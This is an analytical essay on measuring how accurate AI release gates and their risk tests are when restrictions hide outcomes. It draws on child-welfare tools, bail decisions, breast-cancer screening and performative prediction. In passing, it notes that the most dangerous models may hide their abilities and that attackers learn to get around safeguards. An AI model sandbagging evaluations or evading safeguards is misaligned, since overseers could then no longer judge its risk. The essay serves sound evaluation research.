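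This evidence is limited because removal is the authorities' decision, so the counterfactual model may have done well partly by learning what alarms social workers. But defending the observational model would require believing that social workers are no better than chance at telling which families are dangerous. The comparison is good evidence that the standard check selected the wrong model, though the counterfactual model, with an AUC of 0.62, is not a strong predictor.

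The same distortion can make a test look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Only boys are free to attend the tutoring, and everyone who attends passes. The model then appears to raise more false alarms about boys, although it made no mistakes. Similarly, if an AI company's safeguards work better against cyberattacks than against biological misuse, its cyber test will appear to raise more false alarms than its biological test, even if the two are equally good.

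### Tools tested on families already receiving help

Studies of child-welfare tools usually report an AUC against later events, so it matters what help the families received in the meantime. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) pooled 28 studies of 27 tools, with 136,700 participants, and found an overall AUC of 0.686. Tools that structure a professional's judgement had the highest AUC (0.751), followed by statistical tools (0.662) and checklists based on expert consensus (0.580).

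Zhu and colleagues examined whether accuracy varied with the type of tool, its length, its year of publication, who filled it in, and whether it covered the general population or high-risk families. They did not examine whether accuracy varied with the services that families received, or list services among their study's limitations. They rated 22 of the studies as good and six as moderate, but they used a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. Diagnostic tests are used to look for a condition that is already present, so there is less reason to ask whether action taken after the test prevented it.

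The pooled figure could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of how well the tools predict what would happen without help. It is too low if high-scoring families got effective help, and too high if a high score made professionals watch a family more closely and report more of what they saw.

One of the 28 studies shows that a correction can do little when every family receives help. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* (van der Put, Hermanns and colleagues, 2016) tested a Californian risk checklist on 491 families in Rotterdam who had all already been referred to specialised family support. In the next six months, the authorities received reports of maltreatment in 21 of the families (4.3%). The AUC was 0.693, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.589 to 0.797 because there were so few reports.

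Van der Put and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on the checklist may have led nurses and family coaches to report a family themselves, or to arrange help that prevented maltreatment. If help had that effect, they think their AUC is too low. They also note that support was roughly the same for all families and that staff could not adjust its intensity to the score, which limits how large the effect could have been.

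A doubly robust estimate could not recover Y0 from these records, because every family in the study received support. The result describes risk with support, which corresponds to an AI model's risk with safeguards. If support reduced every family's risk by the same proportion, the checklist would rank unsupported families about as well as supported ones, but it would underestimate how often they come to harm. If support helped some kinds of family more than others, even the ranking might not hold for unsupported families.

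### Hospital injuries as an outside check

The Allegheny team looked for an outcome that the child-welfare agency does not decide. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues matched the records of 47,305 children reported to the county with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared children in the top 5% of risk scores with those in the bottom half.

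| Hospital visits, per 100 children | Top 5% of scores | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from any cause | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

(Microsoft's copy of the abstract gives these rates per 1,000. That looks like a slip, because the confidence interval for the first figure, 13.1 to 15.9, is what one would expect for a rate per 100 in a group of about 2,400 children.)

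The scores had no association with hospital visits for cancer. The team included cancer as a placebo test. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so an association would have suggested that high-scoring children were sicker or used the hospital more. These results are much better evidence than removals alone that the tool detects danger to children, because neither the agency nor a judge decides whether a child is injured.

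The placebo test was less reassuring when the team repeated it for version 2 of the tool. In the technical account by Vaithianathan and colleagues, the odds of a later visit for an abuse-related injury were 1.46 times as high for high-risk children as for others. The ratio for cancer was 1.23, with a confidence interval that included 1, meaning no difference. But among children who were not Black, the ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abuse-related injuries, and its confidence interval excluded 1. For these children, some of the association with injuries may reflect general health or hospital use instead of maltreatment. Among Black children, the test found no clear association with cancer, but the ratio for abuse-related injuries was lower, at 1.23.

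The data also cover only one hospital, though most of the county's children use it, and they miss injuries that no doctor saw. Some of the version 2 comparisons counted injuries from both before and after the report, so they can show that the tool identifies children who have already been hurt, but not that it predicts later injuries.

Intervention can change injuries just as it changes new reports. If the county removes a high-scoring child from a violent home, the child may never have the injury that the score predicted. Using hospital injuries as the outcome avoids judging the score against the agency's own decisions, but it still measures what happened after any intervention (Y) rather than what would have happened without one (Y0). If the county's interventions protected high-scoring children more than others, the gap in injuries between the two groups would have been wider without those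 interventions. An evaluator could estimate how much wider by using hospital injuries as the outcome in the doubly robust formula, as long as screeners had left enough high-scoring families uninvestigated.

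## Estimating accuracy when restricted cases have no outcome

Allegheny's screeners left some high-scoring families uninvestigated, which gave evaluators an idea of what would have happened to the rest without an investigation. A developer that withholds every high-scoring AI model has no such cases to learn from. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong when doctors confirm who has the disease only for selected patients.

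Even without outcomes for the withheld models, an evaluator can work out the highest and lowest accuracy the gate could have, then look for information that narrows the range.

### What 100 release decisions reveal

Suppose that a developer has made 100 release decisions. It withheld 20 models and released the other 80 without restrictions, and four of those 80 caused severe harm. (The numbers are invented, and the rate of harm is much higher than anyone would tolerate.) The false omission rate is 4 of 80, or 5%. Every other measure of accuracy depends on an unknown number, k, which is how many of the 20 withheld models would have caused severe harm if the developer had released them:

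- Overall risk = (4 + k) ÷ 100
- Precision = k ÷ 20
- Sensitivity = k ÷ (4 + k)
- Specificity, the share of harmless models that the gate lets through = 76 ÷ (96 − k)

Since k can be anything from 0 to 20, the overall risk is between 4% and 24%, precision between 0% and 100%, sensitivity between 0% and 83%, and specificity between 79% and 100%. These measures all rise together:

| k | Overall risk | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
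|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 79% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 12% | 40% | 67% | 86% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 24% | 100% | 83% | 100% | 0.92 |

The developer's records are the same whether k is 20 or 1. If k is 20, the gate is excellent. If k is 1, the withheld models are exactly as dangerous as the released ones, and the developer could have done as well by withholding 20 models at random.

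A developer with 1,000 decisions in the same proportions would get the same ranges. It would only be more certain of the 5%, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 12% when estimated from 80 models. Withholding fewer models narrows the range for overall risk, because the width of that range equals the share of models withheld, but precision could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

An evaluator has to make assumptions to narrow the ranges. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes one approach, called reject inference by extrapolation. A lender trains a model on the applicants it accepted and uses the model's predictions in place of the missing outcomes for those it refused. For a release gate, this would mean guessing how dangerous the highest-scoring models are from the outcomes of the lowest-scoring ones.

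A weaker assumption is that the withheld models are, on average, at least as dangerous as the released ones. Then k is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 20%. Even this assumption could be false if the most dangerous models are the best at hiding their abilities.

### Lenient and strict judges

Bail judges differ in how many defendants they release, and some courts assign cases to them more or less at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences to compare an algorithm's decisions with those of human judges.

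Take two judges with 100 defendants each. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return for trial. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. To find out whether an algorithm would do better than the strict judge, an evaluator goes through four steps:

1. Start with the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's prediction of risk.
3. Count the riskiest 20 as detained, which leaves 70 released, the same number as the strict judge.
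4. Count how many of those 70 failed to return.

If the answer is seven, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge, who had 12. The evaluator never has to guess an outcome, because the algorithm detains only people whom a judge had released.

Unlike doubly robust estimation, random assignment also deals with information that is missing from the records. For example, a defendant's behavior in court may affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's real risk. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that evaluators can't adjust for such factors if nobody recorded them. But if courts assign cases at random, nervous or defiant defendants should be about equally common in both caseloads.

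Contraction provides no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained, so it can't evaluate a rule that would release 95 people or measure an algorithm's sensitivity across all defendants. The lenient judge's records can still narrow the range for overall risk. The strict judge's records alone put the share of defendants who would fail to return if released between 12% and 42%. The lenient judge's records put it between 18% and 28%, and this range applies to both caseloads because they are alike.

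Many of the same researchers also studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom an algorithm rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were rearrested. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of jailing the next-riskiest defendants. If they had jailed the riskiest first, as ranked by the algorithm, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with 48.2% as many extra detentions, or a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number.

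Those results are good evidence that the algorithm ranked risk better than the stricter judges did, but weaker evidence that it would make better decisions, because a judge may care about things that the measured outcomes leave out, such as the seriousness of a new crime. The study was possible only because judges released many people whom the algorithm rated as dangerous. A strict AI gate would release no models rated as dangerous, so there would be no comparable outcomes to study.

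Some economists also try to estimate the outcomes for defendants whom no judge releases. Under random assignment, the failure rate for a judge who released nearly everyone would be close to the overall risk. No judge is that lenient, so the economists extrapolate from actual judges. In the example, the lenient judge's 20 extra releases led to six extra failures. If the last ten defendants failed at the same rate, there would be three more failures, for an overall risk of 21%. This estimate is probably too low, because defendants whom even a lenient judge detains are likely to be riskier than average.

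Extrapolation can also go wrong because judges differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. The judge who finds the most people liable (59%) correctly blames 95% of the negligent and wrongly blames 5% of the diligent. The judge who finds the fewest liable (51%) correctly blames 55% of the negligent and wrongly blames 45% of the diligent. The first judge is stricter overall but blames fewer diligent people, so a researcher who assumed the judges differed only in strictness could draw misleading conclusions from comparing them.

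AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic judge their own models rather than randomly assigned ones, so one company may restrict more of its models than another because its models are more dangerous. A company could ask several panels to judge the same model to see how much they disagree, but it could carry out only one of their decisions.

Contraction is more promising for decisions about who gets access to a restricted model. If a company received thousands of applications to use functions like Astra's most advanced cyber tools, and assigned them at random to reviewers who differ in leniency, it could find out whether an algorithm would choose users better than its stricter reviewers do. The result would help the company vet users, but would not show whether the model had needed restricting.

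Newer methods for comparing decisions may also help. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with improving on the heuristics that evaluators now use under selective labels and demonstrating their methods in a real criminal justice setting. D'Amour is writing about AI systems that help people make decisions, which is a different task from deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release.

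### Treating agreement as evidence

Some defendants stay in jail whichever judge they get. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use this example to argue that positivity, the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed, is rarely reasonable under selective labels. If experts find a kind of case easy to judge and their decision hides the outcome, the data will never include outcomes for that kind of case.

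Their solution is to assume that experts who consistently agree are right. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions. This is an ordinary prediction problem, because the records include every decision.
2. Use it to find the cases that had almost no chance of an observed outcome. De-Arteaga and colleagues set the limit at 5%.
3. Fill in the outcome that the experts' decision implies. For a defendant whom no judge would release, this would be that the defendant would have offended.
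4. Combine these cases with the observed ones, and give more weight to observed cases of a kind whose outcomes are usually missing.

The last step still requires exchangeability, so unrecorded information can distort it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls to Allegheny's hotline concerning 47,305 children. The outcome was removal from home within two years, which the team could observe only for investigated calls. Outcomes were therefore missing for the children who had seemed safest, the opposite of bail, where they are missing for the defendants who seem most dangerous. Filling in the missing outcomes did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because there were few calls that screeners were almost certain to dismiss.

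The team then altered the data so that screeners dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on the observed outcomes did very badly on part of the task. A standard check missed the problem, which appeared only when the team included the filled-in cases in the evaluation. Because the team made the experts right by design, the experiment can't show whether real experts are right when they agree.

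Experts may agree because they share a mistake. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulated experts with different kinds of shared bias. Combining their judgements with the observed outcomes performed best in every simulation except the one that represented the conditions under which the method fails. An evaluator would struggle to tell which simulation their real data most resembled, because the outcomes that would expose a shared mistake are missing.

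Suppose experts would almost always withhold 12 of the 20 models in the 100-decision example. If the evaluator counts those 12 as harmful, precision is at least 60% and sensitivity at least 75%. But these figures come from the decisions that the evaluator is trying to validate. If the experts had seen the test scores, the evaluator would be using the test's predictions to confirm those same predictions.

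Because developers set low limits for catastrophic risk, experts may all agree to withhold a model that probably wouldn't cause a disaster. If the limit is a 0.5% chance of disaster, they would be right to withhold a model with a 2% chance, but recording that model as harmful would overstate its risk by a factor of 50.

Asking experts directly for the missing probability would be better. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does something similar for neurological patients when treatment decisions have hidden whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions in the usual way for patients whose outcomes are certain, and relies on experts' guesses only for the others. A developer could ask outsiders who haven't seen a model's scores how likely the model would have been to cause severe harm if released, and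 publish their answers separately from the outcomes of released models. That would show whether the test agrees with independent judgement, but not whether either is right, because experts have had little chance to learn how accurate their forecasts of AI catastrophes are.

### Outside knowledge of the total

In the 100-decision example, an evaluator who knew the overall risk could calculate k and, from k, the other unknown figures. If the overall risk were 10%, k would be 6, precision 30% and sensitivity 60%. Even a rough estimate would help, since an overall risk between 8% and 12% would put precision between 20% and 40% and sensitivity between 50% and 67%.

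Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, apply this idea to breast cancer. They used British records on 54,746 women aged 45 or under. About 51% of the women had a mammogram over ten years, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those tested. If nothing were known about the untested women, the overall rate could be anything from 1.5% to 50.5%. But national statistics suggest a rate of about 2%, which implies that the rate among untested women was

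(0.02 − 0.51 × 0.03) ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Balachandar and colleagues call this a prevalence constraint. They built it into a statistical model that estimates each woman's risk from seven recorded features and from unrecorded factors that a doctor might notice, such as pain.

The model's second constraint, based on the doctors' expertise, is the assumption that certain features affect a woman's chance of being tested only through her risk of cancer. Among women with the same risk, for example, height should make no difference to who has a mammogram. Balachandar and colleagues did not make this assumption about age, race, deprivation or genetic risk. Britain invites all women aged 50 to 70 for screening, so age affects testing whatever a woman's individual risk.

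Balachandar and colleagues prove that, on average, fixing one unknown in the model at its true value cannot make the estimates of the others less precise. The prevalence constraint also corrected a mistake in the breast cancer results. Without it, the model estimated that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence. Mammograms are unusual before 50, so the younger women who had them were at much higher risk than others their age. The constraint kept the model from estimating the same risk for untested young women as for tested ones.

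The team checked the predictions by comparing the fifth of women with the highest estimated risk to the fifth with the lowest. Among women who had been tested, 6.0% of the highest-risk fifth and 1.8% of the lowest-risk fifth had a cancer diagnosis. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUC was 0.63 for both the tested and the returning women, close to the results of two established breast cancer models. The follow-up is the more valuable check because it covers women whose outcomes had been missing, although those who returned may still differ from those who did not.

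National cancer statistics include people who were not in the study, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent, because nobody has counted the disasters that would have followed if every developer had released every model without restrictions. The evaluator could estimate the total from the number of likely attackers and their chances of success, as Murray and colleagues did for ransomware, but those inputs are also very uncertain. If the evaluator knows only that overall risk lies between 5% and 20%, k could be anything from 1 to 16, and precision anything from 5% to 80%.

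The expertise constraint is also hard to apply, because it requires a recorded feature of a model that affects the release decision only through the model's danger. Commercial pressure doesn't qualify, and neither does a rival's release, since OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in response to one.

### The correction that employers use

An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hires. If it hires those with the highest scores, their scores will be much alike, and the correlation between scores and performance will be weaker among them than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. The standard correction is

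R = u × r ÷ √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation among the people hired and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. The ratio u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all applicants' scores divided by that of the scores of those hired. If r is 0.20 and u is 2, then

R = 0.40 ÷ √(1 + 3 × 0.04) ≈ 0.38

An employer would get a ratio of about 2 by hiring the top quarter of applicants, if their scores followed a bell curve.

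The formula assumes that the employer selected people by test scores alone. It also assumes that performance rises with scores in a straight line, including among applicants the employer did not hire, and that performance varies around that line by the same amount at every score. The result depends heavily on u. If u were 1.5 instead of 2, the corrected figure would be 0.29.

Psychologists disagree about how often to correct for range restriction. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that influential research summaries had overcorrected. Many of the studies in those summaries had tested existing employees whose employers had not used the test to hire them, so there was less reason to expect their scores to be unusually alike. The summaries had corrected these studies using ratios from studies of job applicants. Sackett's team put the correlation between general cognitive ability and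 job performance at 0.31, below the long-accepted 0.51. Critics replied that existing employees can also be a narrow group, in which case leaving out the correction understates how well a test predicts performance.

An AI developer avoids this dispute because it knows the scores of all its models, including those it withheld, and can calculate u. But it has no good reason to assume that risk rises in a straight line with score. The risk might barely change with score below OpenAI's Critical threshold, then jump above it, where a model opens a new route to harm. A correlation among the models below the threshold would not reveal the jump. If none of the released models caused severe harm, the developer would have no correlation to correct.

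Economists often use a different correction, the Heckman model, which also allows for unrecorded factors that influenced the selection. Balachandar and colleagues show that it is a special case of their model and note that, without further constraints, its estimates depend on the assumed mathematical form of the relationships. It therefore can't supply the missing evidence about high-scoring models either.

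### Too few models, and too much alike

If a developer withholds every model above a fixed threshold, it can't make up for the missing outcomes by testing more models or by retraining the test on new outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed threshold admits only one kind of case, and every admitted case has the same outcome. A decision-maker who keeps updating the prediction rule using only admitted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the rule the full data would support.

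Real gates are less strict than this, because a company's leaders can overrule the test and release a high-scoring model without restrictions. The outcome of such a release would be informative. But the leaders would probably have some other reason to think the model was safe, so its outcome would be a poor guide to what would have happened with the high-scoring models they withheld.

The number of AI models is also very small. If OpenAI had withheld Astra completely, k for its Critical cybersecurity threshold could only be 0 or 1, and precision could only be 0% or 100%. A statistical model with seven features and an unrecorded factor, like the one for breast cancer, could not be estimated from so few cases.

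Successive models are not independent cases either. A developer often builds a new model with much of the data and many of the methods that it used for the last one, and tests it in similar ways. If the test misses a danger in one model, it may well miss the same danger in the next. Suppose that the 80 released models come from eight families of ten, and that outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 80 models then provide about as much information on the average risk as

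80 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 15

unrelated ones. The confidence interval around the 5% false omission rate, already wide, would be much wider.

For the release decision itself, a developer can publish the false omission rate and ranges for the other measures without assuming anything about its withheld models, as long as it has recorded the harm from released ones correctly. It can narrow the ranges with an estimate of overall risk or with experts' forecasts, if it states these separately so that critics can substitute their own. Contraction can help with decisions about individual users but not with decisions about models, and the range-restriction correction is unsuitable because the outcome is rare and risk is likely to jump. None of these methods can determine k for a strict gate. That requires new evidence about high-scoring models, for example from a randomised or natural experiment in which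 some of them face fewer restrictions.

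## Reading a gate's accuracy once it is in use

A developer that releases its flagged models with safeguards, instead of withholding them, can observe an outcome for every model. It can then calculate the test's accuracy every year and track how it changes. Hospitals monitor their prediction models in much the same way. Medical researchers have shown that a model's measured accuracy can fall because the model is helping patients, and can rise because doctors are harming patients by following it.

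### A working gate can make its test look useless

Suppose that a test flags 100 of 200 models. If the developer released all of them without restrictions, 40 of the flagged models and 5 of the others would cause severe harm. (These numbers are invented too.) When a test has only two possible results, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity:

AUC = ½ × (40 ÷ 45) + ½ × (95 ÷ 155) ≈ 0.75

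The developer then adds safeguards to the flagged models, and the safeguards prevent nine in ten of the harms. Now four flagged models and five unflagged ones cause harm:

AUC = ½ × (4 ÷ 9) + ½ × (95 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.47

The test gave the same results as before, and the gate prevented 36 disasters. But those 36 models are recorded as false alarms, so the test now looks worse than guessing.

| Share of harms prevented among flagged models | Harmful flagged models | Harmful unflagged models | Precision | Sensitivity | AUC |
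|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 40% | 89% | 0.75 |
| Half | 20 | 5 | 20% | 80% | 0.67 |
| Nine in ten | 4 | 5 | 4% | 44% | 0.47 |
| All | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.24 |

The AUC falls below 0.5 once the safeguards prevent more than 87.5% of the harms, because flagged models then cause harm less often than unflagged ones.

A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it stops it from coming true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give the high-risk patients fluids and hydrocortisone, the patients' blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Clinicians may then lose trust in the model and stop using it.

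Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They altered the records as if clinicians had treated more of the patients the model flagged and some of those treatments had worked. The AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

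### A harmful policy can make its test look better

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true, or seems more accurate, because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy to relieve their symptoms. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the centre stops treating the patients who have them. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit instead of those who would.

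Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that 60 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients survive for six months when everyone gets radiotherapy. The model's AUC is then 0.60. If the new policy leaves the number of slow-tumour survivors at 60 but cuts the number of fast-tumour survivors to 20, the AUC rises to 0.71. The model looks more accurate even though 20 more patients die within six months.

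Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC stays the same or rises if doctors reserve a treatment for patients with good prospects and the treatment doesn't hurt either group. Either the patients with good prospects do better than before or the others do worse, so the gap between them can't narrow. The policy is harmful if it takes a treatment away from patients who were benefiting from it, or gives a treatment to patients it hurts.

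Neither condition depends on how well the model predicted past outcomes. A model can therefore pass a validation study, even one with patients from another hospital, and still lead to worse care. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

An AI gate adds safeguards to the cases with the worst predicted outcomes, so if the safeguards help, its predictions will usually be self-defeating. They could be self-fulfilling if a restriction did more harm than good. For example, limits on access to cyber models might shut out network defenders while criminals get in with stolen accounts. If this raised the number of harmful models among the 100 flagged from 40 to 50, the AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.78.

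### What a change in AUC can reveal

Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on what people did before they adopted the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possible cases:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
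| Those likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Those likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy policy belongs in the top row. The bottom row applies to a developer that used to release every model without restrictions and now adds safeguards to flagged ones. For that developer, the fall from 0.75 to 0.47 is a sign of benefit.

A second developer might have put safeguards on every model, then adopted the gate so that it could drop them for unflagged ones. If safeguards prevent nine in ten harms in both groups, the old policy led to four harmful models among the flagged and an average of 0.5 among the unflagged, and the AUC was about 0.70. Under the new policy, there are still four among the flagged but five among the unflagged, and the AUC is 0.47. The AUC fell for both developers and their final records are identical, but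 the second developer caused harm by using the gate to drop safeguards.

The table relies on three strict assumptions. The prediction uses a single feature with two values, such as fast or slow tumour growth. The earlier policy treated either everyone or no one. The share of cases with each value is the same before and after adoption. Together, these assumptions guarantee that only one group's outcomes change, which is why the direction of the change in AUC is informative.

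AI gates fit them badly. Models differ in many ways, developers were already restricting some of them before they had formal thresholds, and tests will flag a larger share of models as models become more capable. Developers also lack an AUC from before their gates, because disasters on the scale OpenAI's definition describes have been too rare to calculate one. Even in medicine, van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to find out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by adopting a model without a proper evaluation, and they don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

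### When good calibration means that nothing changed

Safeguards can also make well-calibrated forecasts look wrong. For example, a developer might correctly forecast that 40% of flagged models and 5% of the rest would cause harm if released without restrictions. If it then releases the flagged models with safeguards that prevent nine in ten harms, only 4% of them cause harm, and the 40% forecast looks ten times too high.

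Under the same assumptions as before, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a prediction model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after adoption only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. This means that adopting the model changed no one's chances of the outcome. If 40% of flagged AI models were forecast to cause harm, and 40% still did after the developer added safeguards, the forecast would be accurate because the safeguards had no effect.

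With more than two groups, good calibration is harder to interpret. The gate might have made some models with the same score safer and others more dangerous, and the two effects could cancel out.

The theorem concerns forecasts that assume the old policy. A separate forecast for release with safeguards, here 4%, should match the records if it is right. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hospitals, called prediction under intervention, in which a model estimates what will happen to a patient under a specified treatment. This requires good evidence of the treatment's effects, ideally from randomised trials.

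### Retraining on the gate's own results

A developer whose forecasts no longer match its records may be tempted to retrain the test on the new outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of retraining when predictions are performative, meaning that they influence the outcomes they are about. For example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

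In their notation, θ stands for the settings of a prediction model, D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. A model θ\* is performatively stable if

θ\* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ\*)

A model θ\* is stable if no other model fits the data from θ\*'s own use better, so retraining on those data gives back the same model. A different model could still lead to different data and predict those more accurately than θ\* predicts its own. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data from its use never contradict it.

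Balcarcel and colleagues describe how a hospital could reach such a point. Its doctors use ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only when a model predicts at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If none survive without ECMO, the new prediction will match the records for as long as the hospital follows it, even if ECMO could have saved some of them.

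An AI gate with effective safeguards may have no stable point. Suppose the developer adds safeguards to any model with a forecast rate of harm above 20%. It forecasts 40% for one kind of model and adds safeguards, and the rate falls to 4%. After the developer retrains the forecaster, the forecast is 4%, so the next models of this kind are released without safeguards and the rate returns to 40%. Forecasts above 20% lead to a rate of 4% and all others lead to 40%, so no forecast can be accurate. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss a simple case of this kind, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

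As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, economists including Herbert Simon argued in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously, without jumps. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues that retraining settles down also requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. A gate breaks this condition because moving a forecast from 19% to 21% crosses the threshold and changes how the developer releases the model.

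Farina and Perdomo show that choosing at random among a series of predictive models can restore stability, however outcomes respond to the predictions. But a stable mixture can still allow a lot of preventable harm. In the example, one stable mixture has forecasts just above and just below 20%, and the developer releases about 44% of these dangerous models without safeguards. The average rate of harm is 20%, which matches the forecasts, but the developer could have prevented most of that harm.

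The developer can avoid this cycle by not treating outcomes with safeguards as evidence about unrestricted risk. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) found a related problem with the automatic checkers used to judge a model's answers during training. One checker tested only whether answers to school maths problems had the required format, and made no errors. Before training, its AUC for predicting whether an answer would pass overall was 0.92. After training, the model nearly always got the format right, so most of its remaining failures were of other kinds. The checker's AUC fell to 0.52, even though it still judged format perfectly.

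Nobody had restricted anything in that experiment. The accuracy figure fell because the model had stopped making the mistakes that the checker could catch. In another experiment, with heart-trace data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a checker on a model's newer outputs could make the checker worse, and that keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented this. A developer could likewise keep its evidence about dangerous, unrestricted models when it updates a test.

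### Two arguments from the absence of harm

After a restricted release and a quiet year, critics of the gate may argue that nothing happened, so the warning was false. Its defenders may argue that nothing happened, so the safeguards worked. Both start from the same record, which depends on two unknowns:

observed rate of harm = unrestricted risk × (1 − share of harm prevented)

In the 200-model example, the observed rate among flagged models is 4%. This could mean that the risk without safeguards is 4% and the safeguards do nothing, that the risk is 8% and the safeguards prevent half the harm, or that the risk is 40% and the safeguards prevent 90% of it. The critics assume the first combination and the defenders assume the last.

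An independent estimate of what the safeguards do would settle the matter. Ansari and colleagues derive a correction of this kind for hospitals:

true precision = observed precision − (effect of using the model ÷ share of cases flagged)

The effect is the change in the overall rate of harm. In the example, there are 36 fewer disasters among 200 models, so the effect is −0.18. Half the models are flagged, so the true precision is 0.04 + (0.18 ÷ 0.5) = 0.40. The formula requires an accurate estimate of the effect, which has to come from a causal study of the treatment. Ansari and colleagues think that hospitals can often estimate it once, because a treatment's effect tends to stay the same. This is less likely for AI safeguards, because attackers learn how to get around them.

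A quiet year is even less informative when the disaster is rare. Suppose a developer warned of a 5% yearly chance of disaster. If the warning was false, as critics say, and the real chance was 0.1%, the chance of a quiet year was 99.9%. If the warning was right, as defenders say, and safeguards cut the chance of disaster to 0.5%, the chance of a quiet year was 99.5%. A quiet year is therefore almost no evidence for either side. It is also only weak evidence against a third possibility, that the warning was right and the safeguards were useless. It would take about 14 quiet years to halve the odds of that compared with a false warning.

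The critics need evidence that the model would have been harmless without its safeguards. Weak safeguards would help their case, because if capable attackers regularly got past them, had the model's full help for a year and still achieved little, that year was close to an unrestricted release. The critics would also have to show that investigators would have noticed a successful attack.

The defenders need evidence that there was something to prevent. A large number of blocked requests isn't enough, because many may come from students, security professionals or people who could never have carried out an attack. They would have to show that some of the blocked users were capable attackers, that the model's help would have made a difference to them, and that they didn't get the same help from another model.

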